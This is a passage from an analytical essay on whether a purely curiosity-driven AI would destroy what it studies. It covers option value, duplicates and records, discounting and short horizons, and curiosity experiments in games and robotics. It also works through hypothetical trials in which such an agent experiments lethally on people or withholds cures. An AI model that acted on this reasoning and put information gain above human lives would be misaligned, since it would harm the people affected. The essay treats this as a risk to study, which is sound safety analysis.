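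Orseau's answer therefore works for the information-seeking agent, but it doesn't protect everything whose removal would make the world simpler. The agent has no reason to empty the solar system, but it might want to remove sources of noise near its experiments. When it measures a quantity such as the stretch of a spring, cutting the variance of the random error to a hundredth can provide up to 3.3 more bits of information. If most of the error came from a city's lights or traffic, the agent would have a reason to remove the city. Astronomers usually avoid this problem by building their telescopes elsewhere, but a pure knowledge-seeker would choose whichever solution let it learn more.

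### Watching first and dissecting last

An agent that kills an animal to dissect it loses the chance to observe what the animal would have done next. Suppose the agent learns 1 bit from the first step of watching the animal, half a bit from the second, a quarter from the third and so on, up to a total of 2 bits. Suppose also that it would learn 3 bits from dissecting the animal, which takes one step.

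The best plan depends on how much the two methods overlap. Write $I(W)$ for what the agent learns by watching and $I(D\mid W)$ for what a dissection would still teach it afterwards. The total is

$$I(W,D)=I(W)+I(D\mid W)$$

If the methods reveal entirely different things, $I(D\mid W)$ is always 3 bits, so everything the agent learns by watching first adds to the total. If the dissection reveals everything that watching would, the total is 3 bits no matter how long the agent watches.

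| Steps available | Only watch | Dissect at once | Watch, then dissect in the last step (no overlap) | Watch, then dissect in the last step (full overlap) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 bit | 3 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| 2 | 1.5 bits | 3 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits |
| 5 | 1.94 bits | 3 bits | 4.88 bits | 3 bits |
| 10 | 1.998 bits | 3 bits | 4.996 bits | 3 bits |

Overlap is the share of what the agent learns by watching that dissection would also have revealed. With no overlap, an agent with ten steps watches for nine and then dissects, which gives it almost 5 bits. With full overlap, it gains nothing by waiting, so if it has another use for its time, it dissects at once and moves on to the next specimen. With an overlap of one half, it gains at most 1 bit by waiting.

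Real destructive methods recover some information and lose the rest. Cutting open a songbird shows how its voice organ works, but with today's techniques it won't reveal the whole song the bird learned from its neighbours. An agent that could read the song from the bird's brain cells would have less reason to listen to the bird before killing it. Better instruments can therefore weaken the agent's restraint by letting it learn things from dead specimens that used to require live ones.

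The delay is also short if the agent gives even a little less weight to what it learns later. In the case with no overlap, if each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, waiting one step loses the agent a tenth of the 3 bits from the dissection, or 0.3 bits. It therefore watches only while the next observation would give it more than 0.3 bits, which means it watches twice and dissects in the third step. It watches six times if each step counts 0.99 times as much, and nine times if each counts 0.999 times as much, so reducing the discount per step a hundredfold, from 10% to 0.1%, delays the dissection by only seven steps.

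The agent would spare the specimen permanently only if watching it stayed informative. With a weight of 0.99 per step, an endless supply of 0.03 bits per step is worth 3 bits in total, the same as the dissection, so a specimen that always supplied more than 0.03 bits per step would be worth more alive. But an agent with a finite amount left to learn can't expect that supply to last. If the specimen's behaviour can teach it 1,000 bits altogether, it can expect 0.03 bits or more in at most about 33,000 steps. After those steps, the dissection is worth more than all the watching still to come.

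Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeker would spare the specimen by accident, because it always aims to know as much as possible a fixed number of steps ahead. If there is no overlap between what watching and dissection reveal, it plans to watch until just before that point and then dissect. But the point moves one step later with every step, so the agent keeps postponing the dissection and never does it. It learns 2 bits instead of 5. The agent would stop postponing if it slightly preferred to learn sooner, or if it saw a sign that the specimen was about to die.

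A realistic agent would also make mistakes about when to stop watching. Leike and Hutter prove that a program can get within any chosen margin of the best knowledge-seeking policy if it runs long enough, but there is no general way to tell how long that is. After eight observations, watching the specimen further would yield less than 0.01 more bits. An agent whose plans were within 0.01 bits of the best possible might therefore dissect the specimen at that point, even if the best plan was to wait.

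### The option value of waiting

Economists have studied a similar reason for delay. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974) showed that people who might learn more later should be slower to destroy something they can't replace. For example, a government can wait a year before deciding whether to flood a valley, but it can't undo the flood afterward.

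Suppose a dam would bring in 20 million dollars if the government built it now, and 16 million if it waited a year. The dam would destroy a valley that is equally likely to be worth nothing or 30 million, and a survey will show which within the year. Building now gives an expected gain of 5 million, since the government gets 20 million and loses a valley worth 15 million on average. If it waits, it builds only if the valley turns out to be worthless, so it has an even chance of gaining 16 million, for an expected gain of 8 million. It should therefore wait, even though building now also has a positive expected gain.

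The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that advises on economic policy, calls the value of the information gained by such a delay the *quasi-option value*. It arises only when the outcome is uncertain, the decision is irreversible and there is an opportunity to learn more. In the example it is 7 million, because waiting without a survey would have been worth only 1 million. Traeger's *What's the Option?* (2013) distinguishes it from the option value in Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's theory of investment, which is the whole advantage of waiting over acting now, net of the cost of the delay. In the example, that option value is 3 million.

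All three conditions can hold for a knowledge-seeking agent with a living specimen. Waiting is worth up to 2 bits to the agent if there is no overlap, and nothing if the overlap is full. The government may discover that the valley is worth keeping for its own sake and never build the dam, but the agent can't make that discovery about a specimen, because it values the specimen only for what it can still learn from it. Waiting saves the specimen permanently only if dissection loses its value, for example because the agent finds a harmless scan that reveals the same things.

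The economists' argument is also weaker when the choice isn't all or nothing. If a government can decide how much of a valley to develop, the prospect of learning more doesn't always mean it should develop less. Similarly, an agent might cut a small sample from an animal first to find out whether a full dissection would be worthwhile. The option value of waiting is a stronger reason not to kill the animal early than not to injure it.

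A delay still matters a lot to anyone alive during it. If the agent postponed a fatal experiment on a person by a century, that person would never experience it. The agent might also learn enough in the meantime to make the experiment pointless.

### Duplicates and records

The agent loses less by destroying something if others like it remain. Suppose the agent has 10 bits left to learn about mice in general, and half a bit about each individual mouse. It loses half a bit if it kills one of a thousand mice, but 10.5 bits if it kills the last one, because it can then no longer learn anything about mice in general either.

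Duplicates also make each new dissection less informative. If an agent wants to know what share of a population has some internal feature, and at first considers every share equally likely, dissecting a thousand individuals teaches it about 4.4 bits. Dissecting another 999,000 adds only about 5 bits, so the average gain per individual falls from 0.0044 bits to 0.000005.

This gives some support to Alexander's guess that a curious AI might dissect a few thousand people and then do something else. The rest would survive because the agent had more informative things to do, not because it wanted to keep them. By the same calculation, if the world's population fell from eight billion to eight million, the agent would lose only about 5 bits on each such question.

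People with rare traits would be harder to replace. A genetic variant that occurs in one person in ten million has about 800 carriers today, and would probably have one or none after such a reduction. The agent would therefore have more reason to keep these carriers alive than to keep other people alive, but also more reason to experiment on them.

A record can replace an original even if no duplicate exists. In Alexander's story, the AI scans everyone before it vaporises them. The scans would be enough for an information-seeking agent if all its hypotheses made the same predictions about how someone in exactly the recorded state would respond to anything the agent might do. Otherwise, the original would still be valuable, because the agent could try something new and see how the person responds, while rereading the record wouldn't show which prediction was right.

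The roundworm *C. elegans* shows how large this difference can be. In 1986 biologists published a map of the connections between its 302 neurons. They spent decades studying living worms afterward because they couldn't predict a worm's behavior from the map alone. It left out how strong the connections were, how they changed with experience and how chemical signals spread between cells. A more complete scan would have left less to discover, so the agent's reason to keep originals gets weaker as its scanners improve.

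Records also tend to cover only what their makers thought worth recording. The last known thylacine, a striped marsupial predator, died in a Tasmanian zoo in 1936. Museums have skins, skeletons and enough DNA for geneticists to reconstruct its genome, and a few minutes of film survive. But nobody studied the animals carefully in the wild, so zoologists have had to infer from the bones how they hunted. An agent that expected to think of new questions later would have a reason to keep the original even after making a very good record.

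A society would be harder to replace than its members. Even with a scan of every person on Earth, the agent would still have to predict what they would do together, and errors in such predictions can grow quickly. If the errors doubled every day, a record accurate to one part in a million would be useful for about 20 days, and a record a thousand times more accurate for about 30. There is also only one global civilisation, so the agent couldn't study another if it lost this one. This is the best argument for Musk's view that a curious AI would keep humanity going.

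But the agent wouldn't be interested in everything unpredictable about people. The information-seeking agent ignores noise, which may include some human behaviour. If its best hypothesis treats someone's choice of lunch as a coin toss, and no serious rival hypothesis predicts the choice better, the agent learns nothing by seeing what the person eats. It would also have little reason to keep civilisation at its present size if it could learn most of the same things from a few small, isolated societies.

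### Falling interest and short horizons

As the agent learns, it has less to lose by destroying what it studies. It also has less to gain from further experiments, but the potential loss and gain may not fall at the same rate. An agent that watches first uses up the harmless sources of information and leaves the harmful ones for later. After ten steps of watching the specimen, the next observation is worth about 0.001 bits, while the dissection is still worth 3 bits if its information doesn't overlap with what watching provides.

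An agent with a short horizon has less reason even to wait. In the last step it counts, it has no future learning to protect, so it chooses whichever experiment yields the most information immediately. It dissects the specimen to gain 3 bits instead of watching it to gain 1. If the agent knew that people would switch it off at midnight, it would have the least reason to spare anything in the final minute.

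Giving less weight to later steps has a similar effect, even with no fixed end. Cohen and colleagues measure how far ahead such an agent looks by its effective horizon, the number of steps after which only a small chosen share of the total weight remains. If each day counts 0.99 times as much as the day before, 99 per cent of the weight falls within about 15 months. Suppose the agent could learn 1 bit a day forever by observing a species. It would value this knowledge at only 100 bits in total, so it would exterminate the species to learn 101 bits immediately from an experiment, if it had no better way to learn them.

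A short horizon makes long preparations less attractive. An agent that counted only what it would learn in the next ten days wouldn't spend ten years building a machine for a drastic experiment. It would choose from the experiments it could already carry out, but it would have little reason to avoid one that destroyed something it could otherwise have studied for years.

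## What curious artificial agents have done in tests

Researchers can run the ideal information-seeking agent only in very small worlds, such as Aslanides's mazes. For video games and robots, they build agents that pursue a reward easier to calculate than information gain. Some of these agents have learned to stay alive so that they can see more, while others have lingered among deadly obstacles or thrown blocks out of reach. How much their behavior reveals about a true knowledge-seeker depends on what the researchers rewarded.

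### Stand-ins for information gain

The most common stand-in is prediction error. A neural network predicts what the agent will see next, and the agent's reward is the size of the mistake:

$$r_t=\lVert f(x_t,a_t)-\phi(x_{t+1})\rVert^2$$

Here $x_t$ is the current image on the screen, $a_t$ is the agent's action, $\phi$ turns an image into a list of numbers, and $f$ is the network's prediction of that list. The network keeps training on what the agent sees, so scenes give less reward as they become familiar, and the agent moves on.

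Prediction error, like the entropy-seeking agent's score, can be high simply because an outcome is random. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) contrasts it with learning progress, which rewards the agent for observations that improve the network's predictions and so gives no reward for pure noise. The paper treats information gain as the ideal and tests how closely such rewards can approximate it.

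Disagreement is a better stand-in than prediction error. Researchers train several networks on the same data, each representing a hypothesis, and reward the agent for going where their predictions differ. An outcome's variance splits up much as its entropy does, and equals the average variance under each hypothesis plus the variance between the hypotheses' predictions. Prediction error rewards the whole sum, while disagreement rewards only the variance between predictions. The table applies this to the earlier sealed-box example, counting one outcome of each action as 1 and the other as 0.

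| Action | Prediction error | Part due to chance | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the box | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Press the button | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Toss the coin | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

Disagreement puts the three actions in the same order as information gain does, while prediction error makes the agent indifferent between them.

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues tested this weakness in a maze of nine rooms. They rewarded the agent for prediction error and for reaching the last room. Then they added a television that the agent could switch to a random channel. The agent took far longer to learn to reach the last room, although in some long runs it eventually got there reliably. Aslanides's entropy-seeking agents had got stuck on a noisy tile in the same way.

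### Staying alive to see more

In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) trained an agent to play Super Mario Bros. with prediction error as its only reward. They designed the agent's representation of the game to keep mainly what its actions can affect, so that it would ignore distractions such as leaves moving in a breeze. The agent learned to cross more than 30 per cent of the first level. It also learned to kill or dodge enemies without being rewarded for it. Pathak and colleagues suggest this may be because an agent that keeps getting killed sees only a small part of the game, which soon becomes predictable.

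If the researchers' explanation is right, the result supports the theory that a knowledge-seeker protects its own future learning. It also shows that this tendency does little to protect anyone else, since the agent could explore further by either killing an enemy or dodging it. But the game's designers put the enemies there for players to kill, so the result doesn't show that curiosity makes an agent violent.

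The agent's caution did not get it past a pit 38 per cent of the way through the level. A player can cross the pit only with a particular sequence of 15 to 20 key presses. The agent fell in and died, and it never got a reward indicating that there was more to see on the other side. Another agent, trained on the first level, got worse with further practice on the third, and the average distance it covered fell from 319 to 98. It had already explored everything before a difficult obstacle and had almost no reward left to guide it, so its skills decayed. Pathak and colleagues compare this decline to boredom.

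Burda and colleagues extended the approach to 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. They removed the end-of-game signal, because an agent can score well in some games just by learning to delay it. Their curious agents treated death as just another event, "to be avoided only if it is boring". It usually was boring, because it took the agent back to the start. In Breakout, a player bounces a ball to knock bricks out of a wall. Each hit leaves a more complicated pattern, but losing the last life restores the original wall. The agent had seen that wall many times, so it tried to stay alive.

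Agents that used the same kind of $\phi$ as Pathak's scored higher than a random player in 75 per cent of the Atari games. A curious agent playing 2,048 copies of Super Mario Bros. at once discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity and high scores often go together because game designers reward players for reaching new places. In some games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, a curious agent could do worse than a random player.

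These results are good evidence that curiosity can make an agent avoid its own death without any separate reward for survival. But the agent avoided death because dying led to familiar scenes. If each death had led to a new scene, the same reward would have encouraged it to die. Outside games, a disaster usually produces something new, at least for an observer who survives it.

Restarts also change how patience affects what an agent loses by dying. Suppose an agent needs 500 steps after a restart to get back to the edge of the territory it has explored. If it values each step 0.99 times as much as the one before, this delay removes more than 99 per cent of the value of what it could learn there. If the factor is 0.999, the delay removes only 39 per cent. Without restarts, death would end all further learning, and the more patient agent would lose more.

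In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues trained agents to play Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game with 24 rooms on its first level, and rewarded them only for novelty. Some agents counted only the novelty they would find before the game ended, as if death were final, while others also counted what they would find in later games. The second group explored more rooms, and one run reached 21.

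Burda and colleagues argued that an agent that treats death as permanent might be too averse to risk. By contrast, a human player who fails a difficult jump towards a secret room loses only the time it takes to get back. Burda and colleagues' result fits the theory that a curious agent takes fewer risks if it expects death to be permanent. But the evidence is indirect, because they measured how many rooms the agents found, not how many risks they took.

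An agent can also end its exploration without any warning. In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues had curious agents play both sides of the table-tennis game Pong. The agents learned to keep up longer and longer rallies, which eventually broke the program that ran the game. The background colours began to change at random and the game stopped responding to the agents' actions. The agents could not have known from earlier experience that a long rally would do this, so caution about known traps would not have helped them.

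### Dancing with skulls

The novelty reward in the Montezuma's Revenge tests is called random network distillation. One neural network, with random, fixed weights, turns each screen into a list of numbers. A second network learns to reproduce those numbers for the screens the agent has visited. The agent's reward is the second network's error, which tends to be large for screens unlike those the agent has seen. Each screen has only one correct output, so the reward avoids the main problem that randomness causes for prediction error.

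Burda and colleagues rewarded agents for both curiosity and points in the game Montezuma's Revenge. An agent that sought novelty averaged 8,152 points, while one that sought prediction error averaged 400. The game sometimes repeated an action at random, so an agent near a doorway couldn't predict which room it would end up in. The prediction-error agent went back and forth between two rooms, earning curiosity rewards from this unpredictability.

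Once the novelty-seeker had collected all the points it could get reliably, it often went on playing with dangerous objects. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues call this "dancing with skulls". They suggest that dangerous situations may continue to look new to the agent because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in its experience. In one recorded game, the novelty reward often rose sharply when the agent lost a life or narrowly escaped an enemy.

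The behaviour shows that a reward for curiosity can draw an agent towards danger, but much of the attraction probably comes from using rarity as a stand-in for information, since a rare screen isn't necessarily informative. An information-seeking agent would lose interest in the skull once its hypotheses all predicted the same result for each jump. The agent in the test was also rewarded for game points, so it wasn't a pure knowledge-seeker.

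The same agent dealt badly with an irreversible choice. The first level contains four keys and six doors, and a key disappears after opening one door. The final room lies behind two doors, so the player has to leave two easier doors shut and save the keys. The agent tended to use the keys early, since opening a door earned points at once, and only rarely happened to save them. It valued novelty 500 steps ahead at less than 1 per cent of its full value, so the final room had little influence on its choice. This is evidence against relying on the option value of waiting to restrain a trained agent, because the agent may not plan far enough ahead to wait, even when waiting would let it see more.

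### Throwing blocks and stacking them

*Curious Exploration via Structured World Models Yields Zero-Shot Object Manipulation* (Sancaktar, Blaes and Martius, 2022) describes a simulated robot arm that played with blocks. Its only reward was disagreement between neural networks that predicted how the blocks would move, and it planned its movements to maximize that disagreement.

The arm was regularly moving a block after eight rounds of 2,000 steps and began picking blocks up after about 30. After 50 rounds, a little over an hour of simulated play, it was frequently throwing and flipping them. Agents that learned habits from curiosity rewards, without planning ahead, rarely touched the blocks even after 300 rounds. In this test, the more capable explorer interfered much more with its surroundings, which supports the worry about destructive experiments.

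Sancaktar and colleagues replaced the table with a large plane to stop blocks from falling off, but the arm could still throw them out of its own reach. Each episode lasted only 100 steps and thrown blocks were back within reach at the start of the next one, so the agent had little incentive to avoid losing them.

Sancaktar, Piater and Martius (2023) write in *Regularity as Intrinsic Reward for Free Play* that novelty-seeking robots generally tend toward "chaotic" motion. The robots throw, flip and poke objects, and neglect balancing and aligning them. The paper links this to imperfect predictions and to planning only a short way ahead.

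Chaotic motion increases the reward because it magnifies small disagreements between the networks. Suppose two networks disagree by 0.1 millimetres about where a block will be. If the arm sets the block down, the disagreement stays the same. If the block tumbles and the disagreement doubles at each step, their predictions are about 10 centimetres apart after ten steps. The reward depends on the square of this distance, so it is about a million times larger.

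An ideal information-seeker might also start by throwing blocks, because a tumbling block can reveal small differences between hypotheses, but it would stop once the remaining uncertainty came only from chance. A robot rewarded for its network's prediction errors can keep collecting reward from throwing if the network is too simple to learn the motion fully. The preference for throwing is therefore partly a real effect of curiosity and partly a result of using prediction error as a stand-in for information gained.

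To encourage more orderly play, Sancaktar and colleagues added a reward for regularity, which is highest when the horizontal distances between pairs of blocks have low entropy. Six blocks in a tower have an entropy of 0 bits, because every pair is the same horizontal distance apart. An evenly spaced row has 2.1 bits, and six blocks scattered so that every pair is a different distance apart have 3.9 bits. After a period of free play, the researchers tested how well each robot could use what it had learned. The table gives average success rates over five runs.

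| Task | Disagreement only | Disagreement and regularity | Regularity only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a three-block tower | 40% | 75% | 64% |
| Build a five-block pyramid | 14% | 49% | 25% |
| Pick up blocks and place them | 90% | 90% | 74% |
| Throw blocks | 49% | 32% | 21% |
| Flip blocks | 73% | 63% | 65% |

The differences in flipping are within the variation between runs, but those in building and throwing are clearer. The combined reward made the robot better at building and worse at throwing, without making it worse at ordinary handling. The robot that sought only regularity sometimes put its blocks in a row and then left them alone for the rest of the episode, so as not to spoil the pattern. A pure knowledge-seeker doesn't value order, so it wouldn't have that reason to leave them alone.

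Other curious robots hardly disturb anything. In *SENSEI*, Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues (2025) gave simulated robots a desk with drawers, buttons and blocks, which they could see only through a camera. An agent that sought disagreement mostly stretched its arm, while one that sought novelty mostly moved its arm around the middle of the desk and pressed buttons. In the earlier block experiments, the networks received each block's position directly, which made it easier to find uncertainty in how the blocks moved. The way a curious robot represents the world therefore partly determines what it interferes with.

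Sancaktar and colleagues then had GPT-4, an AI model from OpenAI, compare pairs of images and choose the more interesting one. They used these choices to train a reward for "interestingness" and combined it with disagreement. The agent handled most of the objects more often.

Another test of the method used a dungeon game where the agent has to find a key and use it to open a chest, which ends the episode. An agent rewarded only for interestingness often carried the key to the chest and then stayed there without opening it, because opening it would have ended an interesting situation. The agent that also sought disagreement completed the task much more often.

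The chest example is relevant to Musk's argument that a curious AI would keep humanity because people are interesting. An agent that values the presence of interesting things has a reason to preserve them, as the hovering agent did, but one that values learning about them may use them up. A pure knowledge-seeker is closer to the second kind, although there is much less to learn from a chest in a small game than from a civilisation.

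Sancaktar and colleagues warn that aimless exploration by robots in the real world can cause damage, and hope that a sense of what is meaningful will make exploration safer. *PlayPolicy* (2026) points out that prediction error and novelty don't steer a robot towards safe contact with objects, and bases its robot's behaviour on human play instead.

A robot that chooses its own practice goals can be much gentler. *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (2026) reports 50 rounds of play with more than 30 kinds of object, in which the most common goals were to pull or lift something. In one round, the robot's goal was to slide a black shoe towards itself. The system chooses goals slightly beyond the robot's current skills in order to build a library of useful skills, so its mild choices are little evidence of what an information-seeking agent would do.

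In *Learning to Perform Physics Experiments via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016), agents knocked over simulated towers to find out how many blocks they contained. Some agents could move blocks directly, one at a time, while others had to hit the tower with a fist. The agents with a fist learned faster, possibly because a single blow could move several blocks. Trained agents found the right number more quickly and reliably than agents that interacted with the tower at random.

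Hitting the tower until it collapses is a small destructive experiment, and it supports the premise that a drastic intervention is sometimes the quickest way to get an answer. But the agents had only one question to answer about each tower, so they had no reason to keep it intact for later study.

### Curiosity in language-model agents

Developers now also use the word "curiosity" for agents built on language models, but it often means something else. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, whose authors include Schmidhuber, argue that most current agents of this kind explore by producing varied outputs, not by choosing what would teach them most. They call an agent curious only if it

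- predicts how its environment will respond to its actions,
- improves those predictions from what it observes,
- chooses actions partly for what it expects to learn, and
- keeps what it has learned after the original observations have left its working memory.

For fully open-ended curiosity, the agent must also choose its own questions.

Some "curiosity" rewards fail the first condition. One method, Curiosity-Driven Exploration, rewards a language model for producing text that is surprising by the model's own predictions. This reward doesn't measure what the model learns about the outside world. *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* (2026) uses "curiosity" to describe a phone-operating agent that looks up information when it is unsure how an unfamiliar app works. Looking up information is harmless, but it doesn't show what the agent would do if it could get the information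 only by experiment.

Amayuelas and colleagues identify a few systems that come closer to their definition. WorldLLM writes hypotheses in ordinary language about how its environment responds, then chooses actions to improve them. It worked best with prediction error as the reward, because learning progress was hard to estimate. AutoDiscovery asks a language model how strongly it believes a hypothesis before and after a test on real data, and uses the change to decide which hypotheses to pursue. This change in belief is close to information gain. But AutoDiscovery works with datasets people have supplied, so its experiments don't disturb the things the data describe.

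In *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, Amayuelas and colleagues trained an agent to seek observations that improved the predictions of a second model with fixed weights. They report that this worked only when the agent's actions didn't change the environment. The method therefore suits passive observation better than intervention, but this is because of a technical difficulty, not because the agent prefers to leave things undisturbed.

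Amayuelas and colleagues also propose a test of whether an agent acts in order to learn. Researchers would offer it two actions that are about equally useful for its task, one of which is more informative. A curious agent should prefer the informative action, and the preference should disappear when the researchers remove the reward for curiosity. They could adapt this test to study destructive experiments by making the more informative action permanently damage something the agent could otherwise keep studying. They could then vary how much the agent could still learn from the intact object to see whether the prospect of future learning restrains it.

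## Experiments on people

The curious agents in these tests could experiment on blocks and game characters, but a knowledge-seeking agent in the real world could also experiment on people. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and each person's behavior depends on decades of experience that nobody else fully shares, so the agent would want many subjects.

The agent would also want to decide what happens to the people it studies. Medical records can't always show whether a treatment works, because doctors choose who gets it. If they save a drug for their sickest patients, the people who took it may die more often than those who didn't, even if it helps. An experimenter avoids this by assigning treatments at random. Robertson, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, call random assignment a defining element of a well-conducted study.

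### A trial of two treatments

Suppose 1,000 patients have a dangerous disease. Treatment A saves 80 per cent of those who get it and treatment B saves 40 per cent. The agent doesn't know these rates, and starts by treating every rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely for each treatment. If everyone got A, about 200 patients would die.

An agent that wants to learn both rates equally well gives each treatment to 500 patients. About 100 die on A and 300 on B. The even split also yields the most total information about the two rates, because the agent's information about each rate grows with the logarithm of the number of patients given that treatment. The agent therefore learns most by giving the next patient whichever treatment it has tried less.

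If the agent mainly wants to know the difference between the treatments, it does something slightly worse. The variance of its estimate is

$$\frac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n_A}+\frac{p_B(1-p_B)}{n_B}$$

where $p$ is a treatment's survival rate and $n$ the number of patients who get it. This is smallest when the agent divides the patients in proportion to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.40 for A and 0.49 for B. Statisticians call this Neyman allocation. It puts 55 per cent of the patients on B, and about 420 die.

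Robertson and colleagues point out that Neyman allocation assigns more patients to the worse treatment whenever the two success rates add up to more than 100 per cent, and call this "clearly an ethical problem". The rule assigns more patients to B because its success rate is closer to 50 per cent, which makes its results less predictable. The half-lethal dose was the most informative one for the mice for the same reason. If the treatments saved 60 and 20 per cent of patients instead, the rule would assign 55 per cent of them to the better one.

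The table compares these designs with two gentler ones. In one, the experimenter splits only the first 100 patients evenly and gives everyone else A. In the other, the experimenter divides patients in proportion to $\sqrt{p}$, which causes the fewest deaths for a given precision. William Rosenberger and others proposed this design in 2001. The last column is the standard error of the estimated difference, in percentage points.

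| Design | Patients on A | Patients on B | Expected deaths | Bits about the two rates | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets A | 1,000 | 0 | 200 | 4.3 | No estimate |
| Compare 100, then give A | 950 | 50 | 220 | 6.1 | 7.05 |
| Rosenberger's rule | 586 | 414 | 366 | 7.2 | 2.92 |
| Even split | 500 | 500 | 400 | 7.2 | 2.83 |
| Neyman allocation | 450 | 550 | 420 | 7.2 | 2.81 |

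Compared with the even split, Neyman allocation results in 20 more deaths and reduces the standard error by 0.02 percentage points. An agent that wanted only the best estimate of the difference would accept those deaths for the added precision, though no doctor would.

The agent also has no reason to stop once the better treatment is clear. After 100 patients, typically 40 of the 50 on A and 20 of the 50 on B have survived, and the agent would put the chance that B is better at less than 1 in 10,000. It then has less than 0.002 bits left to learn about which treatment is better. But it also wants to know the exact survival rates, so it keeps splitting patients evenly between the treatments. As a result, 180 more patients die than if it had stopped, and the agent gains about 1.2 more bits.

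The thousandth patient still adds about 0.0014 bits. If another thousand patients arrived, splitting them evenly between the two treatments would teach the agent one more bit and kill about 200 more people than giving them all treatment A. The agent would probably abandon this trial before then, because it could learn more from the same patients by testing a third treatment or a new dose in a trial designed the same way.

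### How researchers limit themselves

Medical researchers use much of the same mathematics, but they accept limits that make their experiments less informative. One is equipoise, the requirement that experts be unsure which treatment is better. That uncertainty also makes a trial informative, so a doctor and a knowledge-seeking agent might well begin the same trial, though the doctor would end it much earlier.

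Before a trial begins, the researchers set stopping rules for how strong the evidence must be for them to end it. An independent committee then checks the results as they come in. The early checks have to be strict, because anyone who looks often enough will sometimes see a large difference that is only due to chance.

Researchers also need consent. People may refuse to take part or leave partway through, and those who do often differ from those who stay, which can bias the results. A pure knowledge-seeker would regard a refusal only as missing data. It would ask for permission only if people behaved more naturally when asked.

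The Belmont Report (Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, 1979) is the main statement of research ethics in the United States. Under its principles of respect for persons, beneficence and justice, researchers should treat people as able to make their own decisions, avoid harming them, and share the burdens and benefits of research fairly. Justice matters because the most convenient subjects are often prisoners, patients in institutions or poor people, who find it hardest to say no, and the agent would choose them for that reason.

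The World Medical Association adopted the Declaration of Helsinki, doctors' own international rules for medical research on people, in 1964 and last revised it in 2024. The current text addresses the knowledge-seeker's goal almost directly. It says that the purpose of research is to generate knowledge, but that this "can never take precedence over the rights and interests of individual research participants".

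Issues in Science and Technology's *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation* traces the rules on human experimentation to Nazi medical experiments and the Tuskegee syphilis study. At Tuskegee, the US Public Health Service followed about 400 Black men with syphilis from 1932 to 1972 to see how the disease developed. It kept them from getting penicillin even after it became the standard cure, because treatment would have ended the observations. So passive observation can be as cruel as an intervention if the observer could have helped. A knowledge-seeking agent with a cure would have the same reason to withhold it.

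### The ECMO trial

Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) uses a machine to add oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body. In 1985 Robert Bartlett and his co-authors at the University of Michigan published a trial of it in newborns whose lungs were failing. According to *Stabilizing Thompson Sampling with Null Hypothesis Bayesian Response-Adaptive Randomization* (2025), they faced a dilemma because they were already convinced that babies were much more likely to die without ECMO. They chose a design that would assign more babies to whichever treatment was doing better.

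The design, randomised play-the-winner, works like drawing balls from an urn that starts with one ball for each treatment. For each baby, the researchers draw a ball, give the matching treatment and put the ball back. If the baby survives, they add a ball for the same treatment, and if it dies, they add one for the other.

The first baby got ECMO and survived. The second got conventional treatment and died, which left three balls for ECMO and one for conventional treatment. The next ten all got ECMO and survived. Given those results, the chance of ten ECMO draws in a row was 3/13, or 23 per cent.

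The trial had treated 11 babies with ECMO and one, who died, with conventional treatment. From that one death, someone who began with no idea how well conventional treatment worked could conclude only that its survival rate was probably between 1 and 84 per cent. If the treatments were equally good and exactly one of the twelve babies was going to die, there was a 1 in 12 chance that it would be the one without ECMO. Critics disputed whether this was a proper randomised trial. The 2025 reanalysis concludes that stopping the trial made sense only if the researchers had good reason beforehand to doubt that the two treatments were equally good.

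*Response-adaptive randomization* (2014) attributes the failure to the small number of babies and to the urn rule, whose results vary a lot and depend on which balls it starts with. *Efficient randomized-adaptive designs* (2009) reports 10,000 simulations of a larger trial with 185 babies. In 114 of the simulations, the urn rule assigned more babies to conventional treatment than to ECMO, while a newer adaptive rule never did.

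To get better evidence, doctors ran a trial in Boston, published in 1989, in which they planned to stop randomising as soon as four babies had died in either group. *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) in pediatric congenital heart disease* reports that 28 of 29 babies survived with ECMO and six of ten without it. *Pediatric ECMO Research* notes that both trials caused controversy over consent and randomisation. A British trial then divided 185 newborns almost evenly between the treatments. A later review of four trials found that 77 per cent of babies survived with ECMO and 44 per cent without.

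The Michigan design spared the babies in its own trial, but its results convinced too few people, and the two later trials gave conventional treatment to another 102 babies. At the review's survival rates, about 34 more of them would have lived with ECMO. This is a serious argument for harsher, more informative trials, because good evidence can save patients outside the trial. The argument doesn't support a pure knowledge-seeker, though, because it would have no reason to tell doctors its findings or give later patients the better treatment.

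Adaptive designs have improved since. Robertson and colleagues simulated trials of 654 patients in which one treatment worked 25 per cent of the time and the other 35 per cent. An even split produced 196 successes on average, and giving everyone the better treatment would have produced 229. Thompson sampling, which gives each patient a treatment with the probability that it is the best one, produced 220. Although this method is meant to help the patients in the trial, it had about a 4 per cent chance of giving the worse treatment to substantially more of them than the better one. With only 200 patients that chance was 14 per cent, twice as high as when a coin toss decided each patient's treatment.

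### Experiments on people who don't know

Medical trials take place in hospitals, under rules that everyone involved knows about, but internet companies can experiment on far more people far more easily.

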